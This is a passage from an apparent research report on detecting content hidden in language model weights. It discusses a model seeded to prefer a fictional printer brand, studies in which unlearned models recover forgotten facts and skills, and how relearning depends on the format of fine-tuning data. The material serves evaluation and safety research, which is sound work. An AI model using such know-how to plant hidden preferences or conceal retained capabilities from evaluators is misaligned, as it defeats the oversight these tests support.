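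As with truth probes, the seeded model could have an advantage merely because it is familiar with the name Kestrel. To check this, the experimenter can teach both models the opposite claim, that Dunmore printers are more reliable. If the seeded model learns this faster too, it is probably just familiar with the names. If it learns the Kestrel claim faster than the control but the Dunmore claim more slowly, it still has a preference for Kestrel.

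Studies of unlearning show that readiness to learn is not the whole explanation. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several methods and, for every one, recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy on pretraining facts it was meant to have forgotten. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), unlearned models quickly relearned skills such as Korean and multiplication. A new model trained from random weights to imitate an unlearned one behaved the same way but relearned the skills much more slowly. The unlearned model must have kept something in its weights that did not show in its behavior and was not passed on to the new model. This may have been the skills themselves or other features that make them easier to learn.

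Researchers also disagree about what to call content that only training brings back. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls knowledge concealed if a prompt can recover it and erased if no prompt can, even though light fine-tuning sometimes restores the erased knowledge. Under this report's definitions, content that fine-tuning restores is still elicitable.

Whether forgotten content returns can depend on the further training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text that did not include the forgotten answers. The answers returned after training on text in the same format about different people, but not after training on text about the same people in a different format. An experimenter who picks further training data by topic could therefore miss content that is still there. Tice's multiple-choice data shared the test questions'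 format and still restored nothing, so the negative result is somewhat stronger than it would have been with Python tasks alone.
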